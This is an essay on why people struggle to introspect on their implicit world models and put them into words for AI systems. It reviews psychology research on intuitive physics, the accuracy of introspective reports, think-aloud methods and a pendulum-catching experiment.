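# The difficulty of introspecting on human world models and encoding them for AI systems

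## What a human world model is and why it seems impossible to hand over

A world model is an internal representation that a person or machine uses to predict what will happen and what its own actions would cause. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1940s to explain how people plan and reason, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried for most of that time to build something equivalent into machines. People seem unable to say what is in their own world models, which seems to rule out the obvious shortcut of copying those models into machines.

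Someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a crowded room has to predict how the surface will tilt as she speeds up, how far it will swing back when she stops, and whether the coffee will spill over the rim. She also has to predict that the man telling a story with his hands is about to fling out an arm, that two guests drifting together will soon close the gap between them, and that a child who has spotted the dog will run without looking. Most adults manage this while talking. If a friend asked her afterwards to write down how she did it, she might write "go slowly, don't fill it to the brim, watch people's elbows". The advice is sound, but a robot given only this would spill the coffee, because it leaves out how slowly to walk, how full the cup can be and which people's elbows to watch.

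A physicist could write equations for the sloshing, but the carrier does not use them, and they do not cover the child and the dog. Researchers have not yet settled what she uses instead, even for the liquid alone. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* treats people's intuitions about liquids as an approximate simulation of many small particles, and leaves open whether people switch to rougher, qualitative reasoning when the simulation becomes too demanding.

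### Craik's small-scale model

The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who broke thinking into three steps in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). A person translates some outside process into symbols, works from those symbols to further ones, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. An engineer can therefore find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. Craik thought that some machines already did the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the tide does. It is a model because of its "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter at the moment. An organism that carried in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own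 possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arose.

Craik expected every such model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from the process it imitates. He also denied that propositions are the essential feature of thought, which matters for anyone hoping to write a model down. The tide predictor contains no sentences about tides, though its designers could have written many because they built it from a theory of tides. Nobody built the brain from a theory, so there is no existing description of its design to consult.

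Current usage is looser than Craik's. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term has no single agreed definition, and in practice it combines stored facts, the ability to predict, and the ability to simulate actions that nobody has taken. The carrier knows as a fact that the sofa stands by the window. She predicts that the man's arm will swing out. She also simulates going round behind the sofa, realises that she would trip over the dog, and never goes that way. Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that separates these abilities, with the solar system as its example. A look-up table holds memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows their positions at other times. Only a simulator that computes gravitational forces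 can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A program with a big enough table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. By their criteria, a neural network has a world model if some simple function can read the state of the world from its internal activity, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, and if that information was not already obvious in the input. They leave the effects of actions to later work, but the person carrying the coffee has to take them into account. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses a ladder of causal reasoning from the computer scientist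 Judea Pearl. Its three levels correspond to abilities she needs: noticing that wobbling cups tend to spill, working out what will happen if she lowers her elbow, and judging afterwards whether the coffee would have stayed in had she gone the other way.

### Knowing something and being able to say it

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what someone does, whether or not they can report it. For example, a person carrying coffee shows that she knows something about liquids when she slows down before turning. Explicit knowledge is knowledge held as a statement, such as "coffee stains". This definition of implicit knowledge lets experiments test whether people can report it. If "implicit" meant "unreportable", people would be unable to report it by definition, and there would be nothing to test.

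Introspection is learning about one's own current or recent mental states in a way that outside observers cannot. Suppose the carrier remembers swerving and concludes that the child must have worried her. This conclusion is about her own mind and may well be right, but she did not reach it by introspection, because any onlooker could have reasoned the same way.

Articulation is putting knowledge into words that another person or a machine can apply. Formalisation is stricter, because it means stating knowledge in a language exact enough for a program to draw the right conclusions from it. "Watch people's elbows" is articulated for an adult listener, who already knows how people move their elbows at parties, but it is nowhere near formalised. A good deal of ordinary advice works only because the listener already has most of the model.

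### How a machine gets its knowledge

One way to give an AI system a world model is for people to write it by hand. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about a tabletop of simulated blocks, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Such a system holds a description of its small world and answers each question by applying rules for reasoning about it. It lacks anything that the programmers left out and that it cannot derive from the rest. Handmade models like this did not scale up to realistic settings.

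The other way is training by prediction. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a language model, engineers feed it a stretch of text, and it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose the text is "she stopped too suddenly and the coffee" and the next word is "spilled". If the network gave that word the probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well without anyone having written a rule about coffee. Mitchell (2023) points out in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* that nobody programs a world model into such a system or explicitly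 trains it to learn one. Whether one forms anyway is disputed. The same method also works on other data, such as video frames and recorded hand movements.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case against handing the model over runs as follows.

1. People rely on a largely implicit world model.
2. They cannot observe this model by introspection.
3. What they cannot observe, they cannot state.
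4. People can give a machine only what they can state, as code or as data.

Therefore people cannot give their world model to a machine.

Premise 1 includes the word "largely", so the conclusion strictly covers only the implicit part of a world model. Explicit facts, such as the boiling point of water, are easy to encode in a machine. With that limit, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

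Premise 1 would be false if people got by without an internal model, or if they worked mostly from statements they had learned and could recite. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took something like the first view about robots in the late 1980s, declaring that "the world is its own best model", as quoted in Quanta Magazine. A carrier who only reacted to each wobble and elbow would need to predict very little, but reaction does not explain how she chooses a route before setting off, or how an engineer rejects a bridge that nobody has built.

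Premise 2, the claim about introspection, would be false if people's reports of how they reached their judgements were more accurate than the guesses of an observer who had watched the same behaviour. The reports would have to be this accurate across much of the world model, not just a few parts of it. Psychologists have run experiments that compare such reports with observers' guesses.

Premise 3 is false if anyone can state a piece of the model that its carrier has never observed. This seems easy to do. The carrier can watch a video of herself and work out a rule that she evidently follows, or a scientist can do it for her. In several of the studies described below, researchers wrote short programs that predict what people will judge or remember. They built these programs from people's answers and errors, without needing anyone to describe their own thinking. The premise as worded is therefore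 too strong. It is still unclear how far the method reaches, since a program for bouncing balls covers a very small piece of what the carrier knows.

The truth of premise 4 depends on what "data" means. If it means descriptions, then a thousand recordings of people crossing rooms with full cups are a likely counterexample, because a network can train on them without anyone stating anything. Such recordings are behavioural traces, which are records of what people did, said or chose. They provide evidence of what people know without describing it. If "data" includes these traces, the premise is false because people can supply data about things they cannot state. On either reading, the useful question is how much of the model a machine can recover from traces, which is an empirical matter.

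Even if every premise were true, the argument would apply only to the human model, and a machine might build a different one from its own experience. Whether that would be a loss depends on what a world model is for. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist view, on which a good model corresponds to reality and powerful systems should converge on the same one, with a pragmatist view, on which a good model captures whatever makes a difference to its user's goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is and how to catch it, but doesn't need to simulate every particle. On the pragmatist view, several different models can be equally good, so a machine could carry the coffee well with a model unlike any human's.

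### One model or many partial ones

The phrase "a" world model in Premise 1 suggests that each person has only one. Some researchers believe this. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* quotes LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on his hypothesis that people and animals have "only one world model engine somewhere in their prefrontal cortex", which they configure for the task at hand. Oh also places association, intervention and counterfactual reasoning within one internal model, but presents this as a framework for a tutorial and does not test it.

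The best evidence for a coherent model comes from intuitive physics, the everyday ability to judge what objects will do. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, describes a program by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick that takes a picture of stacked blocks, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, and runs it forward for a few moments in an approximate physics engine like those in video games. Its estimates of whether a tower will fall closely match people's. With no training on the new task, the same simulation also came close to people's judgements about whether a bump to the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. Such transfer is expected from a working model of blocks and hard to get from a set of rules about towers. However, this model covers only one domain, and a specialised ability for physics need not work by simulation. *A dedicated mental resource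 for intuitive physics* argues that people have a mental resource specific to physics, but allows that it might run on sufficiently general rules.

Other findings are evidence against a single accurate simulator. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, argue that people do kinds of physical reasoning that simulation handles poorly or not at all, and that they make large systematic errors that a simulator would not make. For example, people overestimate how much an object's mass affects how fast it falls, and *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports that they do so even with real objects they can handle.

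In *Broken physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely an event was, or how likely two events were to happen together. In an experiment with 60 participants, people consistently rated two events happening together as more likely than one of those events, and a further experiment with 180 participants ruled out several alternative explanations. No single set of simulations can produce such ratings. If someone imagines a scene a hundred times and counts outcomes, every run in which A and B both happen is also a run in which A happens, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). In later experiments, reported in *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2021) found that people also lose track of which object is which and often get the order of physical events backwards.

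Defenders of simulation answer that people simulate only part of a scene. Bass and colleagues (2022) built a model that simulates only the objects that seem relevant, and tested it on these same probability errors. If a question about two events brings in objects that a question about one event leaves out, the two answers come from different simulations and can be inconsistent.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, worked out how someone might pick the relevant parts without first simulating the whole. In their task, a ball hangs above an array of obstacles and participants predict where it will land. Their program begins with only the ball and the floor. It moves the imagined ball a short way, checks the picture near that point, adds any obstacle it finds, and gradually forgets obstacles it has not needed for a while.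 A rival program picks the set of obstacles that gives the best prediction for the least memory. To see what people had represented, the researchers tested participants' memory for the position of individual obstacles. In an experiment with 220 participants, human recall correlated strongly with both programs' predictions, at 0.87 for the step-by-step program and 0.82 for its rival.

That gap is too small to settle much, so Chen and colleagues designed scenes for which the two make different predictions. Some obstacles lay in the ball's path but made no difference to where it ended up. Others would have made a large difference, but the ball reached them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. The step-by-step program predicted this pattern (a correlation of 0.84), while its rival predicted roughly the reverse (−0.65). This is strong evidence that, in this task,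 people build their model of a scene as they go. Unlike a crowded party, though, the displays were static, with one moving object and a handful of obstacles, all in plain view.

Outside physics, the case for small, temporary models rests partly on how much computation the alternative would take. An ideal reasoner would use everything they know to calculate how probable each answer to a problem is. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) say this would generally take too much computation and be wasteful, since little of what a person knows matters to any one problem. They propose that people retrieve a relevant portion of their knowledge and build a small model from it that gives an answer close enough to the ideal one. In their program, a language model suggests which variables matter and writes the small model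 as a short piece of code, and a standard algorithm then computes the probabilities. They tested it on stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. In the last of three experiments, the stories included complications that other participants had made up, such as an athlete competing with a stomach virus. The program matched people's judgements better than the language model did alone.

Matching answers do not show that the mind gets them in the same way, and Tenenbaum, who worked on the project, considers that an open question. He does reject the idea that people carry around one giant body of code for everything they know. His position may be closer to LeCun's than it sounds, because it is hard to tell from the outside whether a mind reconfigures one engine for each task or assembles a new model each time. *When it all falls down* describes even the "mental physics engine" as a collection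 of processes.

The four-premise argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. It requires only that people predict using internal representations that show mainly in what they do, and a patchwork of partial models and rules of thumb meets that condition as well as a single coherent model would. There is good evidence for this weaker claim, at least in the narrow tasks psychologists have studied. But if people assemble their models when they need them, there is no finished model to hand over, and a machine would need both the background knowledge and the ability to pick out what matters. When people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, no consistent set of probabilities can reproduce their judgements, so the machine's builders must decide whether to copy the error or correct it.

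## What people can and cannot observe in their own thinking

Premise 2 is that people cannot observe their world model by introspection. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how much introspection can reveal, often while talking about different things. Suppose the woman with the coffee turns left at the table, and a friend asks what was going on in her mind. He could be asking about any of four things.

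He might mean the contents of her mind at that moment, such as the sight of coffee near the rim or a twinge of worry about the dog. He might mean the steps of a process: she thought of going behind the sofa, pictured herself tripping, and dropped the idea. He might mean the causes of her turning left, the things that would have had to be different for her to turn right. Perhaps the cause was the dog, or perhaps it was just the cup being in her left hand, which she never thought about. Or he might mean the standing model behind all this, the lasting knowledge that makes her expect coffee to swing back when she stops. That knowledge would also have given her expectations about a wider cup or a bowl of soup, though she thought about neither.

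Premise 2 is about the standing model, but nearly all the experiments are about contents, steps or causes. Without further argument, we can infer little about one of these four from a result about another.

People can introspect on the contents of their thinking more easily than on anything else about it, but they still make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) reports that no major contemporary philosopher believes introspection reaches everything in the mind. Philosophers usually limit it to conscious experiences and attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. Early twentieth-century psychologists who trained people to observe their own experience agreed well on how colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness, but never settled whether people can think without images. More recently, Daniel Dennett and others have argued that most people are wrong about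 their own peripheral vision. People believe they see a broad area clearly, but the clear region is only a degree or two across and moves around. Still, for pain and many other experiences, researchers have no measure they would trust over the person's own report.

### Causes and the stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against introspection in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They doubted that people know how they arrive at their judgements, but granted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning better than any observer does.

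Nisbett and Wilson ran a study in shops, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair of nylon stockings from four pairs in a row. The pairs were identical, but participants preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and when he asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually all denied it, usually with a worried glance at him. The researchers had found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices through the stockings' smell. They guessed that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see.

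In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the experimenter later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

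Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions from these studies and a review of earlier ones.

1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected their judgement. Sometimes they cannot even report that the stimulus was there, or that they made an inference at all.
2. When people explain a judgement, they may not be consulting any memory of how they made it. They may be applying a theory about what would plausibly cause such a judgement.
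3. Some of their explanations are correct, but only because the theory happens to be right in that case.

The last conclusion is the boldest, since it means that even a true report is not evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested it. Participants read a woman's long application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. The experimenters measured a fact's real influence by comparing the average ratings of participants who had read it with those of participants who had not. A separate group of observers read only one-line descriptions of the facts, without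 seeing the application, and guessed how each would affect their own judgements.

For intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and observers' guesses correlated 0.98. Participants' reports had little or no accuracy for the other judgements (−0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility), and observers did about as badly. The two groups agreed closely on every judgement. Each correlation rests on only five points, one per fact, so the exact values mean little. But the pattern is what one would expect if both groups used the same common-sense theory, which works for intelligence and fails for liking. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

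Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. People who had training, or who were interrupted mid-judgement, might also report their thinking more accurately.

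*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study in two ways. They take the target of introspection to be the psychological causes of a decision rather than the decision process itself. They also confuse introspection with other ways of reaching an answer, such as reasoning about oneself or looking back afterwards. On this view, a shopper could be fully aware of comparing the stockings and choosing one without knowing that the order of the stockings had influenced the comparison.

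The distinction seems right. A claim about a cause is a claim about what would have happened without it, and no shopper saw the stockings in a different order. The experimenters could detect the effect only by adding up many people's choices. If causes were never a proper target of introspection, the stocking study is not evidence that introspection is unreliable. But people still cannot find out by introspection what influenced their judgement, which is what someone who wants to copy that judgement into a machine needs to know.

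People may also be wrong about what they thought, not only about what caused their choices. The philosopher Peter Carruthers imagines a shopper who explains her choice by saying that she thought the right-hand pair was the softest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, she is wrong about why she chose it and never actually judged it to be the softest.

Experiments on "choice blindness" give this some support. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. On a few trials the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures, handed the participant the wrong one and asked why he had chosen it. Participants noticed only 28 per cent of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice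 they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the wrong face had. One said he had chosen a woman "because I love blondes" when he had picked a dark-haired one. The researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no systematic difference in confidence, emotion, detail or length. So people can give a normal-sounding reason for a decision they did not make. This does not show that their explanations of real choices are also false, since a false explanation may sound just like a true one.

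### Choices that people describe well

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies on a topic more favourable to introspection, namely how much each feature of an option had counted in a long series of choices. The analysis covered 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two options, which were either hypothetical homes to rent or real films whose trailers they might have to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

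To check the ratings, the researchers needed an independent measure of what had driven the choices. The standard model gives each option a value by adding up its attributes:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the option's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the chooser puts on that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to her. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.375 + 0.20 = 0.575, so she takes the bigger home. Given 100 of her choices, a program can find the weights that best reproduce them.

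Many people take shortcuts, so the researchers also fitted models of three common ones. A person might go by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or notice only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40 per cent of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so Morris and colleagues think those studies probably misjudged how much people know about their choices.

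Participants' reported weights correlated with their fitted weights at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants choosing homes used a single attribute, and those who named it correctly had a near-perfect correlation. Excluding everyone who used a single attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

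The other two studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's own test. The researchers showed each new participant all the choices that one earlier participant had made, and paid a bonus for working out that person's weights and method. These observers had far more information than Bellows's observers, who saw only one-line descriptions. They still did worse than the people who had made the choices, who had received no bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films.

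This would have surprised most specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The advantage over observers is good evidence that people know something about their choices that their behaviour does not reveal. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge plausibly comes from introspection, but do not claim to have proved it. Alternatively, a chooser might know from years of living in flats that she hates small ones, and report that instead of how she chose in the experiment. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, and observers demographically similar to the chooser guessed no better than others. Both findings count against this alternative.

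Another explanation, which fits many of the participants, is that they remembered a rule they had given themselves. Someone who decides early on to take the bigger home, and then does so a hundred times, can later remember that decision. This is real self-knowledge, but nobody doubts that people can report such rules. This explanation applies less well to participants who weighed several attributes, and they were accurate too.

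Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures predicted it consistently, including questionnaires about how much insight people believed they had. Anyone collecting descriptions of human judgement therefore could not rely on people's own assessments to identify the accurate reporters.

### The school-choice study

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, ran similar experiments and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested an assumption behind policies that let American parents choose their children's schools, that parents know which features of a school matter to them. In four experiments, people made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described by seven or eight attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then rated the importance of each attribute and said what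 percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

The importance ratings correlated only 0.35 to 0.40 on average with the weights revealed by people's choices. The stated percentages did somewhat better, at 0.47 to 0.54. Only one of the four samples consisted entirely of parents, and they were about as accurate as everyone else. If people had followed their stated percentages instead of their revealed weights, they would have chosen a different school in 16 to 21 per cent of cases. In the last experiment, most participants also saw an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website, and they relied on it more than they said they did.

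These correlations are about half the size of those Morris and colleagues found, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine reported weights with that person's nine fitted weights. A high correlation means that the person knows which attributes mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer compared reported and fitted weights across people, one attribute at a time. A high correlation means that someone who puts 30 per cent on graduation rate really does give it more weight than someone who puts 25 per cent. If everyone cares most about graduation rate and says so, the first kind of correlation could be high and the second low.

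Fourteen choices also give a much less precise estimate of a person's weights than a hundred do. Cash and Oppenheimer allowed for this by simulating choosers who followed people's stated percentages exactly. These simulated choosers reached average correlations of only 0.69 to 0.79, so the human participants achieved roughly two thirds of what was possible. The analysis did not allow for shortcuts, and the experiments had no observers, so they cannot show whether participants were introspecting or guessing well.

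The two sets of results are compatible. People seem to know fairly well which of the listed considerations mattered to them, but less well how much each one mattered. That is enough for most conversations, but it might not be for a machine meant to choose on someone's behalf, if the stated weights would lead it to a different school in one of every five or six cases.

### Thinking aloud

Instead of being asked about weights afterwards, people can say what they are thinking while they think it. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out when such reports can be trusted. In this account, people can report what they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory. Short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head passes through intermediate results such as 315, which is 7 times 45, and she can say each one as it comes up.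 When she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, so she has no intermediate step to report. Recognising a familiar object may take less than a tenth of a second, and it also leaves only its result in short-term memory.

The instructions in a think-aloud study also matter. Saying aloud a thought that is already in words should take no extra effort. Describing a mental image takes some effort and may slow a person down, but should not change the direction of her thinking. Explaining why she is doing something, however, makes her think about things she would otherwise have ignored. The experimenter should therefore ask people to say whatever is on their minds, and should not ask for reasons.

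Asking participants questions after a task is even riskier. A participant can say yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything. The evidence is much stronger if she says, unprompted, that she was first trying to get X, and her moves fit this. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of them encourages her to make up a theory.

This account explains the stocking study without implying that introspection is generally unreliable. The shoppers had probably never attended to position as a reason for their choice, so they had no memory of it and had to infer an answer when asked. Nisbett and Wilson would agree with this account about the shoppers but disagree about how much of human thinking is like that.

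Both sides cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped them. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who did not remember the hint described the solution as arriving in one step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned the hint. That fits their view that people can report a process if it passes through attention in stages. But Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint. Ericsson and Simon's account explains this result less well,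 because these people reported a step that had not helped them.

Other evidence supports people's reports of the steps in their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Hamilton and Sanford in which people judged whether two letters, such as M and O, were in alphabetical order. When people said afterwards that the answer had come automatically, they had answered quickly, however far apart the letters were. When they said they had run through part of the alphabet, their response times increased with the length of the run they reported. People would find it hard to invent reports that matched their own reaction times so well.

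Practice, however, makes steps harder to report. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Dean and Martin in which people learned lists that paired one set of items with a second, then the second with a third, and finally the first with the third. Most participants said they had used at least one of the middle items as a link. A group that went over the last list ten more times reported such links significantly less often. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which means translating it in advance so that the machine doesn't have to interpret each instruction as it runs. The compiled program runs much faster, but a person can no longer read its intermediate results.

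This makes it hard to get a world model out of people by having them think aloud, because people practise little else as much as handling objects and watching others move. The woman with the coffee might say "dog... other way... careful" as she crosses the room, but she would not mention how far the coffee was about to swing, because she would not be attending to any calculation of it. Similarly, chess grandmasters who consider possible moves aloud often omit whatever led them to recognise the right one. Engineers met the same difficulty when they interviewed experts to write down their rules.

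### Finding the vocabulary

Morris and colleagues also helped their participants by choosing and naming the nine attributes and setting them out in a table a hundred times. Participants only had to say how much each attribute had counted. Nobody describing a world model will have this help. Someone describing how she predicts people's movements at a party, for example, has to work out what the attributes are before she can weight them.

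The carrier will often lack words for what influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially poor at reporting the influence of posture, distance, gaze and tone of voice, because language has few labels for them. They expected the same for events that didn't happen, such as someone not smiling. The carrier may rely on some change in a man's shoulders that she has never named to sense that he is about to fling out an arm. Cash and Oppenheimer similarly suggest that parents may feel strongly that a school is right without being able to justify it with a list of attributes.

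Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has spelled the attribute out. Before seeing any rating scales, their participants described in their own words how they had been choosing. These descriptions could help show how much less aware people are, but the article does not analyse them. They would also be imperfect evidence, because the participants had just read the names of the nine attributes a hundred times.

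An older experiment discussed by Ericsson and Simon shows what can get lost when people put a rule into words. Participants learned to tell which items belonged to a category, writing down their current rule on each trial, and then sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the same items again using only what they had written. The new sorting was closer to what strangers did with the same written rules than to the participants' own original sorting. Participants had apparently known something they hadn't written down, though Ericsson and Simon suggest that the test items may simply have reminded them of earlier examples. The loss was small and occurred mainly midway through learning. The written rules captured almost everything at the start and once people had mastered the category. But this was an artificial category that people could describe in about eight words, and few parts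 of a world model are that simple.

The choice experiments also measured what people want, whereas a world model is about what they expect. A tenant may report correctly that quiet matters more to her than a good kitchen. But she also has to predict how loud the traffic will be in the bedroom at six in the morning, and nobody in these studies asked people how they make such predictions.

Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form. People can report much of what they are attending to and many of the steps they take deliberately, and when they choose among listed options, they know better than an informed observer which considerations mattered. They can even report some of the contents of the small temporary models described earlier. In Chen and colleagues' falling-ball task, for example, participants could recall many of the obstacles they had taken into account. But none of these experiments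 shows anyone observing the standing model itself, and the effect of practice gives a reason to think that people cannot observe most of it.

People cannot observe their own world models, but they can learn some of what those models predict by asking themselves questions. If a woman carrying a cup of coffee asks herself what would happen if she stopped suddenly, she will probably picture the coffee spilling. This tells her one of her model's predictions, but not how she arrived at it, and she had to think of the question first. An interviewer could collect thousands of such answers, but they would be samples of the model's predictions, not a description of the model. When the prediction is about physical events, the answer she gives in words may also differ from the one that guides her hand.

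## When people's actions and their explanations follow different models

Some experiments suggest that people readily give explanations, but base them on a different and less accurate model than the one that guides their actions. This is harder to spot than a lack of access to their world models, which would leave them with no answer. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also answered readily, but their theories were about their own choices. The theories in these experiments are about things like falling balls, so researchers can check them against the right answer.

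### Catching a ball and drawing its path

In 1981 Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues found that many people wrongly draw the path a swinging ball takes after its cord is cut. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, tested whether people who make this mistake also go wrong when they have to act on a prediction. Their sample was 32 students, after they excluded three who often seemed to be responding at random.

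Each student did three tasks. In the catching task, a ball swung from a cord on a computer screen. A picture of a knife showed in advance where the cord would be cut, and the student moved a bucket sideways to catch the ball. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and the student clicked to cut the cord at the right moment. Each of these two tasks had 48 set-ups, and the students did every one five times. Apart from one practice trial per task, the program hid the falling ball and told students only whether it had landed in the bucket. The researchers found no sign that anyone learned from this feedback. In the third task, done on paper, students drew the path the ball would take if the cord were cut at each of four points in its swing.

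All three tasks pose the same problem in physics. When the cord is cut, the ball keeps the speed and direction it had at that moment, and gravity then pulls it down. If it starts at position (x₀, y₀) with sideways speed u and upward speed w, its position after t seconds is

x = x₀ + ut

y = y₀ + wt − ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. To find where the ball lands, one solves the second equation for the time at which it reaches the bucket's height and puts that time into the first. For example, a ball cut loose at the bottom of its swing at 2 metres per second, with 0.8 metres to fall, takes about 0.4 seconds and lands about 0.8 metres further on. At the top of its swing the ball is momentarily still, so it drops straight down.

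Smith and colleagues built a "calibrated" model of someone who knows these laws but is unsure about the scene. A pendulum on a screen could be small and nearby or large and far away, so the model has an adjustable number for how strong gravity appears. Its predictions also get less certain the further the ball falls. In the catching task, the model places the bucket at the predicted landing point plus a random error. The typical size of this error is a + bh, where h is the height of the fall. In the releasing task, the model calculates which release times would land the ball in the bucket, picks the middle of that interval, and adds an error for the timing of the click.

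The researchers fitted the calibrated model's parameters to the students' responses, so a close match alone would be weak evidence for it. They therefore fitted four other models in the same way. In one, the ball drops straight down. In two others, it flies off in a straight line, either roughly along the line of the cord or at some other angle. In the fourth, based on the idea of impetus, it continues along its old arc for a while and then drops. The calibrated model fitted the catching and releasing data much better than any of these.

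The calibrated model's predictions correlated 0.988 with the students' average responses in the catching task and 0.998 in the releasing task. The correct answers correlated almost as strongly, at 0.969 and 0.989, so the students' mistakes are more informative. Students tended to put the bucket too close to the centre of the screen when catching and often overshot when releasing. The model made much the same mistakes, and its errors correlated with theirs at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing. A single set of physical laws, combined with different sources of uncertainty, can therefore account for both patterns.

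Only seven of the 32 students drew paths roughly consistent with the laws of motion, and only two got all four right. Yet the calibrated model best described how 24 of the 32 caught and released the ball. Of those 24, five drew roughly correct paths and twelve drew paths that fit a straight slanting line.

The other eight students caught and released the ball in ways that better fit one of the wrong models. If they had held one mistaken theory of falling balls, their drawings should have matched it too, but none did.

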